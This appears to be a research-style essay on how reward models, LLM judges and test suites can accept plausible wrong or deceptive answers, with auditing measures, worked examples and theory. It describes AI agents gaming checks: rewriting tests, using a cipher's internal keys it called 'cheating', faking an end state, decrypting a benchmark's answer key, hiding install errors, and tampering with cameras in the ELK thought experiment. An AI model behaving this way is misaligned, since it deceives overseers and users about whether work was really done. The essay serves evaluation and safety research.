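# Whether Checkers That Reward Plausible Answers Favour Wrong or Deceptive Ones in High-Stakes Cases

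## What checkers are and why a wrong answer can pass

A checker is anything that scores or approves an AI system's output. It can be a person choosing between two replies, a program that runs code against tests, or another AI model that assigns a grade. Developers rely on checkers because nobody can verify by hand everything a modern system produces. They use the scores to decide which outputs to accept and to train the system. Researchers call the model being trained or selected the "policy".

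Most checkers can establish only whether an answer looks right. That is often good enough, because right answers tend to look right, but some wrong answers do too. If a checker gives these the same score as correct answers, training a policy on that score does not favour the correct ones.

### What the checker has to go on

Many checkers receive only the question and the answer. A reward model, for example, is a language model with a small added component that turns a question and an answer into a single number. Developers train it to predict which of two answers people would prefer. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a widely copied judge prompt from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level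 of detail, then supplies the user's question and two answers. It includes no answer key, so the judge is "reference-free" and can grade accuracy only as well as it could work out the answer itself.

Human raters are usually in the same position, and sometimes a worse one. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues paid contractors to compare video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds on average.

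Other checkers also get a reference answer, already established as correct. A rubric, a list of criteria for a judge to apply, can provide the same knowledge indirectly. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes Rubrics as Rewards, a 2025 method that generates criteria for each question from the question and a reference answer, then uses them to reward the policy. When a language model writes a rubric without a reference answer, the criteria aren't tied to an answer known to be correct.

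For software, the checker can be a test suite, which runs the program and compares its results with the expected ones. A confident summary of the code therefore gets no reward, but the suite covers only the behaviour that its tests exercise. Similarly, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that in mathematics, a verifier that compares final answers ignores the steps, so a lucky guess with an invented derivation gets the same reward as a sound solution. Some developers therefore train process reward models to score each step of the reasoning, but these are also learned models and make errors of their own.

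### How the scores shape a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps:

1. People evaluate outputs of the model, typically by picking the better of two.
2. Developers train a reward model to imitate those evaluations.
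3. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error for a numerical reward, adjusts the policy until its outputs score highly with the reward model.

The reward model usually rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer gets a score $r$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

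The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. A lead of 1 corresponds to a predicted preference of about 73% for the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, whether or not the chosen answers are correct. If raters tend to pick a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy correct one, the reward model that best fits their choices scores the wrong answer higher.

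In the last step, the policy maximises its expected score, usually minus a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. The penalty limits how much the policy can exploit the checker's weak points, but it applies whether or not a high score is deserved.

An LLM judge, a test suite or a mathematics verifier can supply the reward instead of a reward model. Training with a test suite or a mathematics verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, get much of their training this way. Lambert notes that they also go through a great deal of RLHF. One model may therefore be shaped by several checkers with different weaknesses.

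Selection can exploit a checker without any training at all. In best-of-n, a developer generates n answers to a question and keeps the one that the checker scores highest. The model itself does not change. Lambert mentions that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. (If the developer goes on to train the model on the winning answers, that is rejection sampling.)

Selection can magnify a rare error. Suppose one answer in a hundred is wrong in a way that the checker rates above every correct answer. A user who gets a single answer sees such an error 1% of the time, but a user who gets the answer the checker rates highest out of a hundred sees one about 63% of the time. This example assumes a particularly bad checker, and on ordinary work selection tends to help. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested LLM judges on open-ended tasks and found that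 best-of-n selection consistently improved the responses.

### Looking right and being right

The best-known example comes from *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's 2017 blog post presenting RLHF, which reports both a success and a failure.

In the successful case, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. A backflip is hard to define in code but easy to recognise, and something that looks like a backflip on video more or less is one.

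A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watched it from a single camera angle. The hand moved between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be holding it. Evaluators approved, so the reward model learned to score that image highly and the policy learned to produce it. Even careful evaluators could not tell a grasp from a near miss from that angle. Casper and colleagues explain that a reward model cannot recover a difference from people's ratings if it was missing from what they were shown. OpenAI's team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

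Showing evaluators more will not always prevent mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from the observation that evaluators reward what they believe happened. That belief can be false because part of the event was out of sight, as with the hand, or because the evaluator lacks the competence to judge what is in plain view. In their example, an evaluator may have every line of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture and still be unable to say whether it is correct. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction. They class limited visibility as a tractable problem that better practice within RLHF could fix, and the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental one. Part of their evidence is a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which people looking for critical errors in machine-written summaries missed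 more than half of them, even with no time limit.

A wrong answer can pass where proper checking is harder than recognising a plausible answer. A reader can recognise a plausible legal argument by knowing how legal arguments sound, but has to look up the cases to check it. Wang and colleagues observe that a flawed checker might give a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument the same score. If the fabrication is easier to produce, optimisation during training will tend to find it first.

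### Reward hacking and sycophancy

Reward hacking means getting a higher score from the checker without doing better at what its designers wanted to measure. The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues adopt, is stricter and requires that true performance get worse as the score rises. The looser sense is more useful for auditing a checker, because a score that rises while performance stays the same is already misleading.

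*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning, distinguishes hacks that exploit the scoring from hacks that exploit a loosely built environment. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the game's points exploited the scoring by circling a lagoon and hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. A coding agent that rewrites the tests it has to pass is exploiting the environment. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. They classify the robot hand as exploiting the scoring, while Wang and colleagues classify camera-angle tricks as exploiting the environment.

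*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular definition of sycophancy to Sharma and colleagues, who describe it as a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance, so agreement alone is not a fault. Measuring sycophancy therefore requires first establishing whether the user was right.

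A sycophantic answer need not contain a factual error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the response moves towards it, and independent judgement suffers as a result. Warm praise for a weak business plan could meet all three without saying anything false. If a checker rewards this kind of agreement, sycophancy is a form of reward hacking.

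### Wrong answers and deceptive ones

Researchers often write that a model "tricked" or "deceived" its checker. The words cover quite different events.

The simplest kind of wrong answer is an honest mistake, where the model gives its best estimate and that estimate is wrong. A checker may miss the error, but nothing has shaped the error to get past the checker.

Training can also make mistakes convincing. When a policy learns from a checker's scores, the errors that the checker catches lose reward and disappear, while the errors it misses remain, along with any polish that helps hide them. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as it did with the robot hand and with agents for the dungeon game NetHack that collected points by killing monsters near the entrance when their designers wanted them to complete the quest. Dharna and colleagues write that these agents "did not know that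 this behavior was undesirable". Language models can produce more elaborate results. *HARVE* (2026), on making reward models harder to fool, lists convincing faults in legal answers, including invented cases, a missing element of a legal test, and the removal of necessary caveats.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained against judges capable of extended reasoning learned to write adversarial outputs. These outputs earned high scores from a stronger judge and also deceived other LLM judges on a popular benchmark. "Deceived" here describes the effect on the judges, whether or not the policies represented anything in those outputs as false.

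An answer is fully deceptive only if the model represents it as false and gives it anyway. *Tmax* (2026), on training agents to work in a computer terminal, documents two cases that come close. One task required an attack on a cipher. The agent imported the cipher's internal keys, called this "cheating" in its reasoning, and submitted the result as its solution. On another task, the agent could not find the original files. It reasoned that the evaluation probably checked only the final state, then set out to create that state by hand. Both cases come from what *Tmax* describes as a light check, and both attempts scored zero, so they are not evidence that checkers reward such behaviour. They do show that it occurs, though establishing this required reading the agent's reasoning.

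A checker that receives only the output has to give identical answers the same score, however the model produced them. We therefore could not tell how many of the wrong answers it accepts were deceptive, even from an exact count of them. We would need evidence from the model's reasoning, its internal states, or the answers it gives when its reward does not depend on the checker.

Whether checkers that reward plausible answers favour wrong or deceptive ones in high-stakes cases is therefore several questions. How often does a given checker accept a wrong answer, or prefer it to a correct one? Does training or selecting against the checker make this worse? Do answers that flatter, bluff or misreport score above honest ones, including an honest "I don't know"? And does any of this hold in high-stakes cases, where a single accepted error does serious harm that later correction cannot undo? The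 answers may well differ, even for one checker. For example, flattery has no effect on a test suite, but the suite can still pass a program that fails on an input its tests left out.

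## What to measure

An auditor can turn these questions about a checker into four testable claims, each with its own numbers:

1. *The checker accepts many wrong answers.* The false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, tests this.
2. *It scores wrong answers above matched right ones.* The test is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, in which the wrong answer gets the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.
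3. *Selecting or training against it fills the accepted set with wrong answers.* This needs the false-accept rate and the correct share of accepted answers, both before and after.
4. *Any of these faults is worse in high-stakes cases.* This needs the same numbers for the high-stakes cases alone, and the cost of the errors that get through.

A checker can accept many wrong answers without favouring them over right ones. For example, a checker that accepts every answer has a false-accept rate of 100% but doesn't favour wrong answers.

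### Error rates

A checker can reach a false-accept rate of zero by rejecting everything, so an auditor also needs the true-accept rate, the share of correct answers that it accepts. Discrimination is the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, such as a checker that accepts at random or accepts everything. A negative value means the checker accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Statisticians call this Youden's J, and some papers rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and report it as balanced accuracy.

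A checker can have high accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, and still have a very high false-accept rate. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The judges typically accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback, so their false-accept rate was above 75%. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time. One that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

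*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where the more accurate judge is the worse choice. Of 1,000 responses, 83 were violations. The judge with 90% accuracy let 36 of them through, while the judge with 85% accuracy let through 20. The second judge has the higher discrimination, 0.61 compared with 0.49. Discrimination also determines how well a judge can compare two models, because the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by the judge's discrimination. With a discrimination of 0.3, a real improvement of 10 points shows up as 3. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) supports this in practice. Across 30 combinations of judging method and underlying model, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with how faithfully the judge ranked the agents.

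Keeping errors out requires a different measure from comparing models, however. A checker that accepts all correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 0.6, the same as one that accepts 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones. Where a single accepted error does serious harm, only the second is usable, so auditors assessing checkers for high-stakes use have to report the false-accept rate separately.

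Discrimination is no substitute for matched pairs either. A checker could accept every answer to an easy question and reject every answer to a hard one. If there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the policy gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, the checker's discrimination is 0.8. Yet it always gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same verdict.

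### The gap between approval and truth

The judge-truth gap is the share of answers that the checker accepts minus the share that are correct. Write $a$ for the policy's accuracy, $F$ for the false-accept rate and $R$ for the false-reject rate, the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. The true-accept rate is then $1-R$. Accepted answers are either correct or wrong, so the pass rate is

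$$p = a(1-R) + (1-a)F$$

and subtracting the accuracy leaves

$$\text{gap} = p - a = (1-a)F - aR$$

The gap between measured and true accuracy is at most $1-a$, where $a$ is the policy's true accuracy. It reaches this ceiling when the checker accepts every wrong answer ($F=1$) and rejects no correct one ($R=0$). Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives the ceiling and uses it to predict which systems are exposed to overstated scores. The worst checker can overstate accuracy by only 10 points for a policy that is right 90% of the time, but by 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time.

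An unsound checker can still have a small gap, because the two terms can cancel. If half the answers are correct and both error rates are 30%, the gap is zero.

Zhou measured the gap on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, before and after training a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers. The figures below come from one training run, except for the final accuracy, which is an average over three.

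| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| False-accept rate | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| True-accept rate | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| Discrimination | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Pass rate | 0.716 | 0.918 |
| Judge-truth gap | 0.507 | 0.716 |
| Ceiling on the gap | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Correct share of accepted answers | 28% | 21% |

Out of 1,000 answers before training, 209 were correct and the judge accepted about 201 of them. It also accepted 515 of the 791 wrong ones, for a total of 716. After training it accepted about 195 correct answers and 723 wrong ones. (Over all three runs the final pass rate averaged 0.938 and the gap 0.735, so this run is the mildest.)

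The accepted set did fill up with wrong answers, but the judge never accepted them at a higher rate than correct ones. That would require a discrimination below zero. As long as discrimination is above zero, accepted answers are correct more often than the policy's answers in general. Here, 21% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 20% of all answers, so the judge's approval had come to carry almost no information. About 91% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it rejected only 8% of the output.

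The judge's false-accept rate depends on which model's answers it grades. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of training with automatic rewards, mention a reference-free verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. They recommend measuring both false-accept and false-reject rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and reporting a ground-truth reward alongside the training reward. A false-accept rate measured on a fixed set of old answers may be far too low.

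One training run is not enough. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two, so an auditor who did only one run could have reached either conclusion.

For best-of-n selection, the equivalent measure is gap@k, which is the judge's pass rate on the answers it picks from k candidates minus the share of those picks that are correct. On programming problems, Zhou found that gap@k grew from 0.20 with one candidate to 0.588 with sixteen, while the share of picks that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

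### An average that hides the costly cases

All of these rates count each error once. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what can go wrong when errors differ in cost.

A checker grades 10,000 answers, 100 of which are high-stakes. Half the answers in each group are wrong, so there are 4,950 ordinary errors and 50 high-stakes ones. The checker accepts 5% of the ordinary errors (about 248) and 60% of the high-stakes errors (30). Its overall false-accept rate is under 6% (about 278 of 5,000 errors).

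Suppose that an accepted ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and an accepted high-stakes error does 1,000. The ordinary errors then do about 248 units of harm and the high-stakes errors 30,000, or about 99% of the total. A developer who eliminated every ordinary error would cut the overall false-accept rate to 0.6% but reduce the total harm by less than 1%.

Most of that concentration comes from how much harm each high-stakes error does. If the checker accepted only 5% of high-stakes errors, the same rate as for low-stakes ones, they would still account for about 91% of the harm, though the total would be one eleventh as large.

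A random sample would contain too few wrong high-stakes answers to measure this. Of 500 answers drawn from the 10,000, about five would be high-stakes, and two or three of those would be wrong. Estimating the 60% rate to within 10 points takes around 90 wrong high-stakes answers, more than the whole set contains. Auditors therefore have to collect such cases deliberately and weight them by their real frequency when they compute any overall average.

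Medical imaging provides a precedent. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on unlabelled, clinically important subsets. Large subsets dominate an average, so it can hide poor performance on small ones, even when the test uses held-out data.

The severity of errors also varies between language models with the same error rate. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, had 21 open-weight models answer 10,000 factual questions and graded each error on a scale from harmless slip to fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6% of the time. Among the more serious errors, each extra point of severity made errors about 13 times rarer for Ministral but only 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek. Merging the scale's nine levels into five almost completely changed how the models ranked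 on these rates of decline. The results therefore support recording severity more strongly than they support any particular way of summarising it.

The people who set the severity weights have to know what the answers are for, and should preferably set the weights before they see how the checker did. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* that severity depends on context, so a wrong date might be trivial in one document and dangerous in another. In Wang's study, three human raters agreed well with one another, while LLM judges overstated the severity of about a third of the errors they rated mid-scale.

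### Building a hidden answer key

Every measure so far requires knowing which answers are correct. The auditor can use a hidden answer key, which is a set of correct answers that neither the checker nor the policy has access to. The auditor grades the policy's answers against the key, has the checker grade the same answers, and counts how many are correct and accepted, correct and rejected, wrong and accepted, and wrong and rejected. The auditor can then calculate all the rates from those counts.

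For GSM8K, Zhou used the dataset's published solutions as the answer key and a program to check whether final answers matched it exactly. The key was not used in any prompt or in training, and the training questions were separate from the audit questions. For programming problems, hidden unit tests served as the key, and an automated check searched every judge prompt for leaks.

The policy may have already seen the answers to published questions. That raises its measured accuracy and shrinks the gap, which makes the checker look better than it is. The problem is worse for policies that can search the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that an agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions it attempted from MedMCQA, a medical benchmark. They recommend isolated environments, private test sets and search logs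 that auditors can inspect.

Encrypting the answer key may not help if the password is also public. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 identified the web-search benchmark it was taking, BrowseComp, found the encryption method and password in public code, and decrypted all 1,266 answers. Anthropic later flagged further unintended solutions and lowered the model's multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%. The average barely changed, but an auditor of a checker needs to know about each such case.

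Writing new questions is safer but takes more work. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 unpublished problems whose answers were easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Many of the physicists adapted a calculation from a recent paper, changing its parameters so that the old answer would not help anyone guess the new one. The team then assigned values to the symbols in each problem to make the answers numerical. A program could then compare the answers, so scoring did not depend on an LLM judge, which would have introduced its own errors.

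Even so, the answer key contained mistakes. The team at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions.

Apparent model errors are often faults in the grader or the benchmark. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review apparent errors on six benchmarks and decide whether the model's answer was wrong, the grader had failed to recognise a correct answer, or the question or reference solution was defective. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, only 4 of 152 apparent errors were the model's. One grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the answer key had the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

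Errors in the answer key matter most when the policy is usually right. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, but the key marks 45 of those as wrong. The checker accepts 10% of the wrong answers and 96% of the correct ones. The auditor therefore counts 145 answers as wrong, including the 45 mismarked ones. The checker accepts 53 of the 145, so the auditor reports a false-accept rate of 37% instead of 10%.

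The three-way attribution used by Ansari and colleagues is worth copying, but in an audit of false accepts, experts should also check a random sample of the answers accepted as matching the key. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by one model. That finds correct answers marked wrong, but not wrong answers accepted because they match a wrong key.

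### When there is no key

Often there is no complete key, but experts can label a sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the sample to estimate the checker's error rates and then correct its pass rate on everything else. Solving the pass-rate equation for accuracy gives

$$a = \frac{p - F}{(1-R) - F}$$

The formula's denominator is the checker's discrimination. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points, but the estimated accuracy in that example is close to zero. With the same error rates and a pass rate of 50%, the formula gives an interval about 21 points wide.

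The correction still works if the policy's accuracy changes, but only if the checker's error rates stay fixed, and training can change them. Before Zhou's training run, the formula gives the true accuracy of 21%. Applying the same error rates to the pass rate after training would give 85%, when the true accuracy was 20%. Re-estimating the error rates from fresh labels would remove the bias, but discrimination had fallen to 0.059, so each percentage point of error in the pass rate would become 17 points of error in the estimate.

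*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the checker's estimated error rates in a statistical test that controls the risk of a false positive, which suits deciding whether to approve a system. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows error rates to differ between regions of the output, as they would if the checker were worse on high-stakes cases.

If experts can verify a few answers but can't label the policy's output at scale, they can insert errors into the verified answers and count how many of the altered answers the checker accepts. This measures the false-accept rate only for planted errors. The rate may well be higher for a trained policy's own errors, because training can select for errors that get past the checker.

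Nobody can measure the false-accept rate without labels. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), about a coaching simulator for dental hygiene, sets three conditions for a judge to meet before an expert spends time on it: usable scores, consistency with other judges, and no detectable favouritism towards models of its own family. These checks can rule out a judge without using an expert's time, but a judge that passes may still be wrong. Clegg and colleagues propose sending critical judgments to people whenever automatic evaluators disagree. This misses errors on which the evaluators agree. In Zhou's audit, judges from three model families all accepted the same 581 wrong answers.

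## When average accuracy is enough and when to assume the worst

An auditor can test a checker on a sample of typical answers or search deliberately for answers that fool it. Sampling gives an error rate that the auditor can weigh against the consequences of errors, but it may miss the error that matters most. A deliberate search may find that error but doesn't show how often it will occur. The choice depends on whether anyone can correct an accepted error in time, and on how heavily training, selection or people will exploit the checker's weaknesses.

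### Low and high stakes

Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A music recommender is a plausible example. If it starts to make bad suggestions, listeners skip a few songs and the developers retrain it.

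In such a setting nobody has to anticipate the difficult cases. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but training on the new cases corrects it, and the total cost of the bad period is small. Christiano states the goal formally. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can change the expected outcome, $k$ the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up with the data, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The system should then fall short of an ideal one by a total of no more than about

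$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

which is $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$ per decision. If $\rho$ is 1 and $k$ is 100, the average shortfall is about 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million (ignoring a constant factor). But if one decision can do 1,000 units of harm, it takes a million times as many decisions to get the average down to the same level. A promise about the long run is worth little when one early mistake can do most of the damage.

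Mathematicians can prove this kind of bound for convex problems, a well-behaved class. Neural networks fall outside that class, but Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for them.

The argument also assumes a perfect objective, so a checker that keeps missing the same errors is still a problem when stakes are low. Retraining on its verdicts would repeat those errors. No single answer mattered much in Zhou's grade-school mathematics experiment, yet training on the judge's verdicts raised the judge's false-accept rate. Christiano similarly argues that society could deteriorate in many tiny steps, none of which people understand. Average accuracy is enough only if something other than the checker exposes its errors before they add up.

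### How far sampling can go

Sampling can still help when errors are costly, provided that the tolerable error rate isn't too low. Suppose an auditor gives the checker $n$ independent wrong answers and it accepts none of them. If its true false-accept rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

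$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 cases produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. These cases are all wrong answers, so if the policy is right 90% of the time, experts have to label about 300,000 of its answers to find 30,000 wrong ones.

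A good checker can easily fail this test. It needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 285,000 to have a 90% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure.

The cases also have to be independent. If the auditor produces 30,000 questions by changing the names and numbers in 300 templates, and the checker tends to fail on whole templates, the evidence is closer to 300 cases than to 30,000. The labels have to be right too. If the experts overlook the same errors as the checker, the auditor won't count those answers as wrong, however large the sample.

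Even a sound bound applies only to the policy that produced the answers. If the answers the checker scores highest are errors that make up 1 in 10,000 of the output, best-of-100 selection raises their share to about 1 in 100, even though the model is unchanged. Training changes the model itself, so the bound no longer applies and the auditor has to establish a new one.

### Training as an adversary

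The case for assuming the worst goes as follows:

1. The checker scores some wrong answers above correct ones, even if the policy hardly ever produces them.
2. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for the high score.
3. Wrong answers that were too rare to appear in the auditor's sample can therefore become common.
4. In a high-stakes setting, some of them do their harm before anyone can relabel and retrain.

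The third step can turn a very rare wrong answer into the most common one. If RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model has weight $\beta$, the policy that best balances score against this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score. Suppose one wrong answer starts at a probability of one in a million and scores 1 point above all the others, which tie. Its probability rises to about 2% with $\beta = 0.1$ and above 99% with $\beta = 0.05$. An auditor who sampled 30,000 answers from the starting model would probably not have seen it.

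This argument holds even if the model doesn't intend anything. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that when a helper system provides the training signal, part of what the main system is trained to do is exploit the helper. The adversary may be just "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network).

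Training selects for high scores, though, rather than for wrong answers, so a wrong answer wins only if it scores higher than the correct ones or is easier to find. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* makes a related distinction between being optimised against and drawing from a pool that happens to contain bad options. If an opponent wants a bad option, its existence is enough to cause a problem, whereas in a search that doesn't favour bad options, the risk depends on how common they are. Training against a checker is between the two, since it selects answers regardless of whether they are true but favours those the checker overrates.

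### The guarded diamond

Better data may not remove the problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to operate or follow. The system includes a predictor, which takes a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out plans whose predicted videos look good. A plan that stops a thief looks good, but so does one that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera.

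To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. One proposed solution is therefore to add a "reporter", a component that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on simple cases where they are confident of the truth, hoping it will also answer honestly in cases they can't follow.

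At least two quite different reporters could come out of this training:

- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has represented about the vault and puts it into human terms. If the diamond has gone, it answers that the diamond has gone.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer. If the tampering would fool a person, it answers that the diamond is safe.

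In every training case the person's belief is correct, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training error. If the labels include a mistake, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistake.

Harder training cases expose only some faulty reporters. A trusted insider could tamper with the vault in ways that other people would miss, then label those cases correctly. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts, because those concepts are enough to understand anything the insider devised. Such a reporter would still fail on an attack that relied on physics unknown to people.

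The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a strategy that uses pairs of cases. The diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, but a hacked camera makes the images identical. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening.

This thought experiment shows that two reporters can fit the training data equally well, but not which one training would produce. Christiano, Cotra and Xu say that this isn't obvious. Even so, an auditor can't use high accuracy on cases that people can judge to distinguish a checker that tracks the truth from one that tracks human opinion. The auditor needs cases where people would be wrong and the truth is known in some other way, such as from a hidden answer key.

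### When evaluators see only part of what happens

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF when the person rating an AI agent sees only some evidence of what it did, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer whatever seems more valuable given that belief. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then favours the policy with the highest *apparent* value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, which may differ from its true value, $J$.

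An outcome can look better or worse than it is. Let $E^+$ be the average overestimate across a policy's outcomes, counting zero where there is none, and $E^-$ the average underestimate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

If every answer is either right or wrong, and the evaluator either accepts or rejects it, this is the judge-truth gap. $E^+$ is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and $E^-$ is the share that are correct but rejected.

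Lang and colleagues define two faults, each relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher apparent value and a larger average overestimate.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower true value and a smaller average underestimate. It gives up real value to make a good impression.

Their theorem compares a policy that is truly best but doesn't have the highest apparent value with one that has the highest apparent value but isn't truly best. If what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises apparent value and lowers true value, so by the equation above, $E^+ - E^-$ must rise. That requires $E^+$ to go up, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ to go down, which is overjustification.

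Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install another package, CUDA. Installing only the drivers is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the outcome is worth −4 when the error appears in the log and −5 when the agent has suppressed it. A suppressed error leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers, so the evaluator has to guess which happened.

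| What the agent does after the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| *CUDA succeeds 50% of the time; evaluator's suspicion 50%* | | |
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| *CUDA succeeds 10% of the time; evaluator's suspicion 90%* | | |
| Stops | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA, logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA, hides errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

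"Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. At 50% suspicion, the evaluator values such a log at −2, halfway between −5 and 1. An agent that hides errors gets 11 half the time and an apparent −2 the other half, so it appears to average 4.5, although its true average is 3. Training therefore favours hiding errors, a case of deceptive inflation, over the honest installation, whose true and apparent values are both 3.5.

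A more suspicious evaluator would fix this case. If its suspicion is above about 83%, it judges an unexplained silence to be worse than a logged error, so the honest installation scores higher. But in the second case, where the agent should stop, the suspicious evaluator takes the short log for a hidden failure. The agent then makes a hopeless attempt to install CUDA just to show that it has nothing to hide, which is an example of overjustification. When the chance of success is below one in three but above zero, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the best policy in this example.

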